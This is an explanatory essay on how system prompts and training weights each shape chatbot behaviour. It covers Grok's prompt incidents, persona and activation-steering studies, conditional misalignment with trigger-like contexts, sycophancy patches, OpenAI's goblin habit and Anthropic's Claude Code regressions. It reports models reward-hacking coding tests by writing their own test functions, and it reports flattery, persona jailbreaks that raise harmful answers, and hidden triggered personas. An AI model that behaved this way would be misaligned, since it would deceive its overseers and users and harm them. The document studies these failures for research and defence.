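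This ranking gives a bad line in the system prompt the same authority as a good one. A model that has learned the hierarchy well may keep following the bad line even when a user objects, because the operator ranks above the user. In May 2025, Grok would apologize and then return to the subject of South Africa, which fits this pattern, although xAI hasn't said how it trained Grok to handle such conflicts.

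### Limits on operators

AI developers limit what an operator can demand. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe alternative answer. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent.

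Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), whose newsletter collected Grok's replies in July 2025, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Root-level instructions, which have the highest authority, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, and context alone can override guidelines, the weakest kind. The new version also lists harmful instructions from users or developers as a source of risk, alongside manipulation by third parties and the model's own failures.

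Operators still have a lot of control over the opinions a model expresses. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the Spec makes objectivity the default but lets developers and users explicitly request a particular perspective. The model shouldn't infer such a preference from what it thinks someone wants to hear. A developer could therefore have a chatbot argue for one political party. An instruction to present a false claim as true would presumably conflict with honesty, another of the five values.

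The July 2025 line about matching a post's tone would be harder to catch. It looks like an ordinary style instruction, and it does harm only when the post is hateful. Nothing in the system prompt alone falls into a forbidden category, so a model would have to recognize the problem when answering a particular post. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases like this.

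Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules of action. A model with good judgment might refuse a harmful instruction that no rule anticipated. It might also refuse a strange but legitimate one, which would make it less useful to operators.

Written limits work only as far as the model learns them in training, and Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. Written limits also can't protect users from a developer that wants to change those limits, since the developer controls the training. They would be more useful against an unauthorized prompt edit like the one xAI described in May 2025, because an employee who can rewrite a prompt usually can't retrain the model.

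### Whether "override" is the right word

If training taught the model to obey its operator, a harmful answer that follows the system prompt also results from training. "Override" is a fair word for the outcome, because the product no longer behaves as its developers intended when they trained it for safety. But the word is misleading about the mechanism, because one trained tendency outweighs another without anything in the weights being switched off.

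A simple model makes this more precise. Let a be the log-odds of a harmful answer without the instruction, and let b be the amount the instruction adds. The probability of a harmful answer is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b)))

Two hypothetical models with a = −5 and a = −10 both give harmful answers less than 1% of the time without the instruction, so they would look about equally safe in ordinary tests. An instruction with b = 7 raises the first model's rate to 88% but the second's to only 5%. Since b is the same for both models, the difference comes from how strongly training had discouraged the harmful answer.

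### A prompt against fine-tuning

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how system prompts and training affect Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned a copy to accept harmful requests, without a system prompt. They then tested both the original and the fine-tuned copy with a system prompt telling them to refuse such requests, with one telling them to accept, and with no system prompt.

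| System prompt | Original model accepts | Fine-tuned model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
| Accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues stress that neither prompt fully reversed the training. But both came fairly close. The malicious prompt raised acceptance by 76 percentage points in a model that had refused everything, and the safety prompt lowered it by 74 points in a model that had accepted everything. When both models had the same prompt, their training still made a difference of about 25 points in acceptance.

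The figures come from one wording of each prompt, and a different wording might have worked better or worse. They are also better evidence about direct orders than about the Grok incidents, in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody told the model to accept harmful requests.

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with milder traits. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights to prefer either logic ("Thinking") or personal values ("Feeling"), two categories from the Myers-Briggs personality test. They then added prompts that asked for the opposite trait.

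In one task, the models chose which machine to play based on past rewards. An untrained Llama model with 3 billion weights chose a machine with fewer past results 74.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the Feeling version. With a Thinking prompt, the figures rose to 78.6% and 66.3%, so the effect of training shrank from 43 points to 12. In another example, the opposing prompt reversed the trained tendency.

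Prompts had an even larger effect on how the models described themselves. In the three models with complete results, a prompt always changed answers to a personality questionnaire more than training did. One model gave "Feeling" answers 2.2% of the time under one prompt and 95.7% under the other. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to check whether a prompt has changed a model's decisions.

### A default character and its alternatives

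Zhao and colleagues attribute the training's remaining influence to a default persona that affects the model even when a prompt asks for something else. This belongs to the second explanation, in which a model that has learned to continue stories, speeches and forum posts can write as many kinds of character, and the helpful assistant is only its default. A system prompt or a thread full of hostile posts may then lead it to write as someone with different values.

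In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for the default character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. While a model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that fitted a role, which gave each role a position in the model's activation space.

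The main direction in which the roles differed was almost the same in all three models. Evaluators, consultants and similar roles were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The models' ordinary answers were near the professional end. The researchers subtracted the average for role-played answers from the average for ordinary ones and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

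Next they pushed the activations along this axis. When they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

To see how this affected safety, Lu and colleagues paired harmful questions with prompts from a dataset that assigns a persona likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. They then tried to hold the activations near the assistant end with this rule:

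h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is a layer's activations, v is the axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie toward the assistant end. If that value is below the floor τ, the rule raises it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves the activations unchanged.

In Qwen and Llama, this "activation capping" cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and reported the best, so the figure may somewhat overstate the effect. It is still better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the models' internal state and the behavior changed as a result. A 60% reduction from those starting rates still leaves more than a quarter of the responses harmful, which suggests that a shift of character was only part of the problem.

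A model can also drift from its default character without a hostile prompt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the three models stayed close to their default assistant character when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI. Such drift isn't always harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

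### Whether the assistant's preferences remain underneath

A persona prompt might change only what a model writes, or also which options it favors internally. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. They used those choices to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's activations how much it favors a task.

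They then compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. With no persona prompt, the probe scored the harmless tasks 4.52 higher on average. With a prompt for an "evil" persona, it scored the harmful tasks 1.15 higher. A similar probe trained on a separate text-analysis model didn't show this reversal, so the wording of the conversations probably doesn't explain it. The researchers could also move the chance that Gemma chose one task over another from about 1% to 99% by adding the internal direction to that task and subtracting it from the other.

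Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same across the seven personas they studied. This is weak evidence against taking "override" to mean that the assistant's preferences always remain under the evil persona and the prompt merely keeps them out of the answer, since such preferences could exist in a form the probes can't detect. The probes were also somewhat biased toward the persona they were trained on, and the preference for harmful tasks was much weaker than the usual preference for harmless ones.

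### How training ties behavior to a context

Fine-tuning can change a model more in some contexts than in others. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 versions of two small models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to adopt one of four behaviors: mentioning goblins, flattering users, cheating on coding tests or reasoning briefly. They measured how narrowly each version had learned its behavior by subtracting the behavior's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt.

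Behaviors learned under a prompt close to the default character, such as "You are a helpful assistant", tended to spread to other prompts, while those learned under a more distant character tended to stay with that character. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

To test whether closeness causes the spread, the researchers first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would under no prompt. They then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt. The gap between that prompt and the others fell from 26 to 5.6 points. The same step narrowed the gap less for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3.

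If a behavior can stay tied to the context it was trained in, a model may pass a safety test simply because the test doesn't resemble that context. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that were dangerous only when they contained fish. When the dangerous recipes made up 20% of the training data, the model gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

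Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. In earlier work, training on such data had led the model to identify as Hitler when a question included a particular formatting instruction. They tried to prevent this with "inoculation", which means adding a system prompt during training that gives the model another explanation for odd answers. Their prompt instructed the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.

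They then asked the model its name, with the formatting instruction included:

| Version and system prompt | Answers naming Hitler |
|---|---|
| Trained without inoculation, no system prompt | 31% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | Almost none |
| Inoculated, with the prompt used in training | Nearly 100% |
| Inoculated, told to be funny when role-playing | 0% to 90%, depending on the training run |

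Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make the model return to its Hitler persona. The model seems to have associated the persona with the prompt's wording more than with its meaning. The researchers excluded one of their ten training runs because inoculation had failed in it, and a different inoculation prompt gave much better results, so the percentages aren't typical of fine-tuned models.

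The training prompt also changed how often the inoculated model called itself Hitler far more than it changed the rest of the model's behavior, so a chatbot that uses that name isn't necessarily much more dangerous on other subjects. On general questions about its views and wishes, the inoculated model gave harmful or hostile answers 6% of the time with no system prompt and 13% with the training prompt.

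Another of their experiments provides part of a comparison that the Grok incident of July 2025 lacked. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a system prompt describing the model as malicious, and later tested it under other prompts. One of these was nearly identical to two lines that xAI had blamed for the incident, about offending politically correct people and reflecting a post's tone. Under this prompt, the model trained on insecure code gave especially many misaligned answers, but the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not become misaligned.

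This supports the view that those lines alone wouldn't corrupt every model, and that Grok's weights mattered too. The test was incomplete because it left out the hostile posts Grok was answering and the third line xAI blamed, which was about being engaging.

### Refusing more or judging better

Most operators use system prompts to make a model more careful. A prompt could do this by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it more likely to refuse any request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate these two effects in 13 models.

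Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model is better at refusing unsafe requests while answering safe ones. A lower c means the model refuses both safe and unsafe requests more readily.

The researchers wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each prompt had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a fallback rule for uncertain cases. Ten open models answered 850 requests under these prompts.

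The choice of priority affected response bias (c) much more than sensitivity (d′). Of the eight prompts, those that stressed refusing had the lowest average c, 0.302, and those that stressed answering had the highest, 0.553. All 13 models shifted in that direction. Clearer wording also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those with a fallback rule, but d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

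With d′ fixed at 2.37, roughly the average, switching from an "answer" prompt to a "refuse" prompt would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%. It would also raise refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

Models differed far more than prompts did on both measures. Training therefore mattered more than the system prompt in this experiment, though none of the prompts told a model to do harm. The analysis is also weak in how it counts refusals. Another language model sorted the answers without seeing the requests, and it agreed with a human rater on only 68.6% of a sample of 105.

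### How deep in the network a prompt acts

A prompt could change the calculation in most of a language model's layers or in only a few. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured this in 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They ran 100 questions with no system prompt and with each of 20 short ones. For every layer, they scored how similar its activations were with and without the prompt, from 0 to 1, and counted the layer as altered if the score fell below 0.95.

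These are the averages for the 14 smaller models:

| Type of prompt | Share of layers altered |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Format of the answer | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

Prompts for more unusual characters generally altered more layers. A prompt for a Shakespearean actor altered 61.2% of layers, compared with 36.2% for a kindergarten teacher. Safety prompts had no more effect than minimal ones. The difference between persona and safety prompts persisted in the larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts altered 9.1%.

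Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them, which would explain why users can get around the prompts so easily. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because its questions covered facts, reasoning and creative writing, so an instruction to refuse harmful requests usually didn't apply. A safety prompt should change little when a user asks an innocent question.

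Usama and Chang also found that telling a model it had no restrictions altered almost the same layers as telling it to be safe. The two instructions could still have different effects, since they could push those layers in opposite directions. The researchers used coding questions to confirm that the altered layers affected behavior, and such questions provide little evidence about refusals.

A change to a few layers can also have a large effect on behavior. The malicious prompt in Zhao and colleagues' experiment raised acceptance of harmful requests from 0% to 76.1%, and Usama and Chang themselves suggest that a small adjustment near the end of the network may be enough to switch refusals on or off. The share of altered layers is better evidence of how much a prompt changes the model's internal processing than of how dangerous the prompt is.

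### Which behaviors prompts move most

The experiments and incidents suggest a rough order, from the behavior that prompts change most easily to the one they change least:

| Behavior | Effect of prompts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, format and claimed identity | Very large | Usama and Chang; Liu and colleagues |
| Topic | Very large in one incident | Grok's replies in May 2025 |
| Political stance | Substantial, but hard to predict | The New York Times test of Grok's prompts |
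| Refusals | Small with ordinary safety wording, very large with hostile prompts | Gupta and Tanwisuth; Zhao and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| Telling harmful requests from harmless ones | Small | Gupta and Tanwisuth |

The positions of topic and political stance are the least certain. None of the controlled experiments measured how often a prompt makes a model bring up a subject in unrelated answers. The New York Times tested political stance in only one company's model.

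Whether a prompt overrides a model's trained refusals depends on what the prompt asks for. An instruction to be careful only adjusts a tendency the model already has. A prompt that assigns the model a character with no scruples can change its answer to most harmful requests, at least in the open models tested.

### Small models and frontier models

The most precise comparisons of the effects of prompts and weights come from the smallest models. Zhao and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues used none larger than 8 billion. Lu and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion, but it was an older one that Meta released in 2024. Dubiński and colleagues used two large commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only after fine-tuning them on unusual data.

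Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three recent frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because of the cost, they gave each model only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt. These models too refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing, but the samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect with much confidence.

Better training could make frontier models either more or less vulnerable to runtime changes. More reliable refusals would make a malicious system prompt less effective than it was in Qwen3-4B, but a model that obeys operators more reliably would also be more likely to follow a harmful line that looks innocent. Model size alone doesn't predict vulnerability either. In Usama and Chang's study, the share of layers that prompts altered leveled off at about 20% in the larger Qwen models but rose with size to 64% in the Llama family.

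## System prompts used to hold down trained habits

Operators also use system prompts to suppress bad habits a model picked up in training, without waiting to retrain it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and a year later with another model's habit of mentioning goblins.

### The stopgap for GPT-4o

Late on Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt, replacing instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly" and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The public comparison of the two versions comes from a leak. A user called elder_plinius, known for getting around chatbots' restrictions, had copies of both, and Willison posted the differences.

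According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the old prompt's line about vibes didn't cause the flattery, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The old prompt therefore probably contributed less to the flattery than Aidan McLaughlin suggested when he said that the update had launched with a faulty system message, for which OpenAI had found an "antidote". The new prompt was a temporary workaround for a habit in the weights.

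OpenAI has not published any measurement of how much the edit helped. It said only that the aim was to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The rollback began on Monday, so the new prompt was the only fix in place for less than a day.

After the rollback, OpenAI also adjusted the prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in production, according to the GPT-5 system card. GPT-5 was still about 70% less sycophantic than GPT-4o on live traffic, so whatever the prompt change achieved, it left a lot of sycophancy for retraining to remove.

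### How much an instruction can reduce flattery

Better measurements exist for newer models. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed a model over five messages for the answer the user wanted. For example, a manager might insist that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, with no evidence of intent. A second language model graded these conversations and, in a separate set, checked whether the first had ignored, distorted or overridden the feelings and choices the user had shared.

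The researchers tested eight models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that put accuracy first. They also wrote a balanced prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, and tried it on four of the models. These are the failure rates for two of them:

| Model | System prompt | Sycophancy | Lack of empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
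| GPT-6 Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, and almost all the remaining failures were mild. But it made all eight worse at responding to feelings, and about half of those failures were serious. The balanced prompt avoided most of this decline. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it by hand against their own grading rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. OpenAI tried to strike the same balance in its replacement prompt for GPT-4o, which included the phrase "warmly yet honestly".

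The April 2025 edit may not have worked as well as the accuracy prompt, because training had just rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing users. The accuracy prompt cut the odds of a sycophantic conversation by a factor of about 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 23 for Gemini. With the same reductions, a model that flattered users 90% of the time would still do so 28% to 43% of the time.

### How the goblins reached the weights

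ChatGPT users could once select a "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension through playful language.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

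The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists "because ovens are filthy little goblins" among the phrases users reported. A second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

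The prompt included an instruction to be playful but none to mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at training. It used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. This figure measures how widespread the bias was, but not how much it raised the scores.

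OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context. Its explanation of how the habit spread has roughly these steps:

1. With the Nerdy prompt in place, the model writes several answers to a request. One calls a software bug a "little goblin" and earns a higher reward than a plainer answer.
2. Training adjusts the weights to make answers like that more likely. The model uses the same weights when the Nerdy prompt is absent.
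3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for later training, including some with goblins.
4. The model learns to imitate those examples and produces more goblins, which can enter the next round of training data.

A little calculus shows why the second step can affect other prompts. Let s_N be the Nerdy prompt, s₀ an ordinary one and y the answer with the goblin. A simple training step changes the weights from θ to

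θ′ = θ + ηA g_N

where η is the step size, A is how far the answer's reward exceeds the average, and g_N is the gradient of log p_θ(y | s_N, x). The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the answer's probability fastest. If g₀ is the corresponding gradient under the ordinary prompt, the log-probability of the same answer there changes by approximately

ηA (g_N · g₀)

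The product g_N · g₀ is positive when similar changes to the weights make the answer more likely under both prompts. The habit then spreads to the ordinary prompt, even though training never rewarded the answer there. If the product is zero, this step has almost no effect on the answer under the ordinary prompt.

OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. They could still be much rarer without it. In a hypothetical example, a tenfold rise takes the share of answers mentioning goblins from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

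In the finished product, the increase varied greatly by personality. According to OpenAI figures reported by PC Gamer, mentions rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default. They fell with Efficient and Professional. The prompts for those two personalities may have accidentally suppressed the habit, since an efficient answer has little room for metaphors.

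Zhao and colleagues recreated part of the process in a small model. When they taught the model to mention goblins only under persona prompts, it did so in 63.8% of answers under those prompts and 0.4% under others. They then repeated the experiment with a model that had first learned the habit without a system prompt. That model mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers under the persona prompts. Under other prompts, its rate rose from 46.4% before the persona training to 68.0% afterward.

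So a habit learned under one prompt doesn't always spread to others, but once a model has it in ordinary contexts, more training under a persona can strengthen it everywhere. This makes the reuse of answers in OpenAI's account especially important, because it could have introduced the goblin habit to ordinary contexts. The comparison is imperfect, since Zhao and colleagues trained their model on example answers, while OpenAI saw the spread during reinforcement learning. The most direct test would be a training run without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

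### The instruction in Codex

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit was in the weights.

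The data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, it produced something that looks more like a goblin.

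Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI then added a line to its instructions telling the model never to talk about goblins, the other listed creatures or animals in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line appeared twice in the instructions OpenAI posted publicly. OpenAI may have repeated it because one copy didn't work well enough, or the repetition may be an accident of how OpenAI assembled the prompt.

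The instruction had no effect in products that didn't include it. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted logs from agents that ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a separate program. At least one had used "goblin" several times in a day, which Gizmodo took to be a substitute for a word like "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "one of the reasons" for the instruction.

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin-suppressing lines, for users who want to "let the creatures run free". OpenAI did not report how often Codex mentioned goblins with or without those lines.

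GPT-5.5's goblin habit came from training, and deleting the instruction that suppressed it would bring it back. Mother Jones compared the episode to Grok's "white genocide" replies, as a sign that chatbots are too easy to manipulate, but xAI said that an instruction had caused those replies and that deleting it fixed them.

### Prompt patches and retraining compared

| | Prompt patch | Retraining |
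|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Much slower; GPT-5 came more than three months after the flattering GPT-4o update |
| Reach | Products that include the line | Every product that uses the new weights |
| Trained tendency | Still there | Weaker, if the training works |
| Reliability | From very good to useless | Often better, but training can introduce new faults |

Restoring old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can be almost as quick as a patch. It was less attractive for the goblin habit, which went back at least to GPT-5.1, because OpenAI would have had to give up several generations of improvements.

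System prompt patches vary widely in reliability. The accuracy prompt removed most of GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy, but Musk complained in July 2025 that hours of work on Grok's system prompt had not fixed the model's behavior. A prompt also failed in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole that let it write its own test function and earn full marks as long as the function ran without an error. After training, the model exploited the loophole while giving a wrong solution in 49.8% of its answers. With a new system prompt telling it to solve problems normally and not to resort to "reward hacking", the rate was 53.6%.

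The researchers got much better results by adding a penalty during training for drifting from the original model's answers when there was no system prompt. Under the prompt that forbade cheating, the cheating rate fell to zero, while the share of correct solutions stayed at about 45%, compared with 39% before any training. The same idea could have helped confine the goblins to the Nerdy personality. When Zhao and colleagues taught a small model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, with little effect under the training prompt. The penalty can't repair a finished model without more training.

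Retraining can also fail to remove a habit. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two studies in which models still learned sycophancy from carefully filtered data, and they argue that nobody has yet established a training method that fixes the problem. Goblins are easier to filter out than flattery, because a program can search for the word "goblin" but no list of words identifies flattery.

### Whether a working patch is enough

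A system prompt instruction is a reasonable fix for a harmless quirk. Codex users who never see a goblin have little reason to care what the weights would do without the instruction, and retraining GPT-5.5 just to remove some odd metaphors would have been a waste of effort. An instruction is also easier to inspect and undo than new weights. Outsiders could read the line about goblins and judge it for themselves.

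The argument is weaker for a habit that can hurt people. A programmer who builds a counseling app on a model that flatters users may not know that it needs a corrective instruction, and someone editing the prompt later can delete the instruction by mistake. Even with the instruction in place, some failures can remain, and they matter more when a user asks whether to stop taking medication than when the model calls an oven a goblin.

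A patch can also make the underlying fault harder to find. Mentions of goblins were easy to notice and count, and OpenAI traced them to a badly designed reward and to training data that spread its effects. If OpenAI had simply banned the word in November 2025, users would probably have seen fewer goblins, but the reward might have stayed in use for later models.

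## Changes in the software around the model

In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that made the same Claude models do worse work. One was a line in the system prompt. The other two affected how long the model thought and how much of its earlier reasoning it could read. On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem describing in unusual detail how the software around a model can fail.

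### Less thinking by default

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and more reasoning usually improves the answers. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then complained that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen.

In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks, but it was much faster and avoided the very long waits. The company made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April the company made high the default again, and it later gave Opus 4.7 an even higher default.

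This was a deliberate tradeoff, which Anthropic now says was the wrong one. The tests may have understated the decline in performance, because an average over many tasks can hide a large drop on the hardest ones. People who use Claude Code mainly for hard problems would notice that drop most.

### Reasoning that kept disappearing

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Reprocessing a long conversation for every request would take a lot of computation, so the servers cache the processed text. They discard it after a long enough pause, and the next message then takes much more computation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code. With 900,000 tokens of context, one message after an hour's break could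 use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then go back to sending everything. Because of a bug, it deleted old reasoning with every request for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block.

A programmer might come back from lunch and ask for a repair. The model works out that the billing software depends on a date function that looks wrong, so it makes the repair elsewhere. Two requests later, the context still contains the edit but no longer contains the reason for it. Although the model's weights have not changed, it may now "correct" the date function and break the billing software.

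If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning about the current task disappeared. The deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances faster than usual, although the change was meant to have the opposite effect. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its own costs and was using speed as an excuse. The two motives are hard to tell apart, since processing fewer tokens is both faster and cheaper.

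### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic tried to curb this through training, the product's display and the system prompt. On 16 April, when the model launched, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more.

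In the later ablation, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The postmortem doesn't explain how the line caused harm. One possibility is that the short notes a model writes between tool calls help it work, since each later token depends on them. Anthropic says the damage came "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might have been harmless in a different prompt.

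According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic removed a line from it, and got better results with a script that countered those instructions. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the instructions the user quoted, such as "short and concise", weren't the line Anthropic had removed, and the script also addressed several other problems.

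### Why it looked like a worse model

The three changes were in force at different times:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March – 6 April | Medium effort, deleted reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 7–9 April | Deleted reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 10–15 April | None | None |
| 16–19 April | Length limits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

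On 1 April, a user who kept the default effort setting and left sessions open over lunch would have had both problems at once, while one who had chosen high effort and never took long breaks would have had neither. Collectively, users reported an intermittent decline that lasted for weeks and had no consistent symptom, and many concluded that the model itself had become worse.

The best evidence that the model's weights hadn't gotten worse is that the API was unaffected, since worse weights would have harmed answers there too. This evidence depends on the company being right about the API, but the separate causes it found in Claude Code make its account more convincing.

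Anthropic's tests missed the problems for several reasons. The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one.

With the length limits, the evaluations were too narrow, and a 3% drop is also hard to see. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 500 tasks in an evaluation. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is

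√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points would look like noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, testers would need about 3,700 tasks per version. Comparing the two versions task by task would reduce that number. Anthropic hasn't said how large its evaluations were.

Anthropic now promises to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of each line. It also promises that more employees will use the public build, and that any change that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, after a trial period. When Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, the reviewer found the caching bug using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

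These controls don't address one of the complaints that InfoQ collected, which is that Claude Code passes subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and only the detailed logs show it. A person at the keyboard may notice a poor result, but in an automated series of tasks it can go unnoticed until several steps later.

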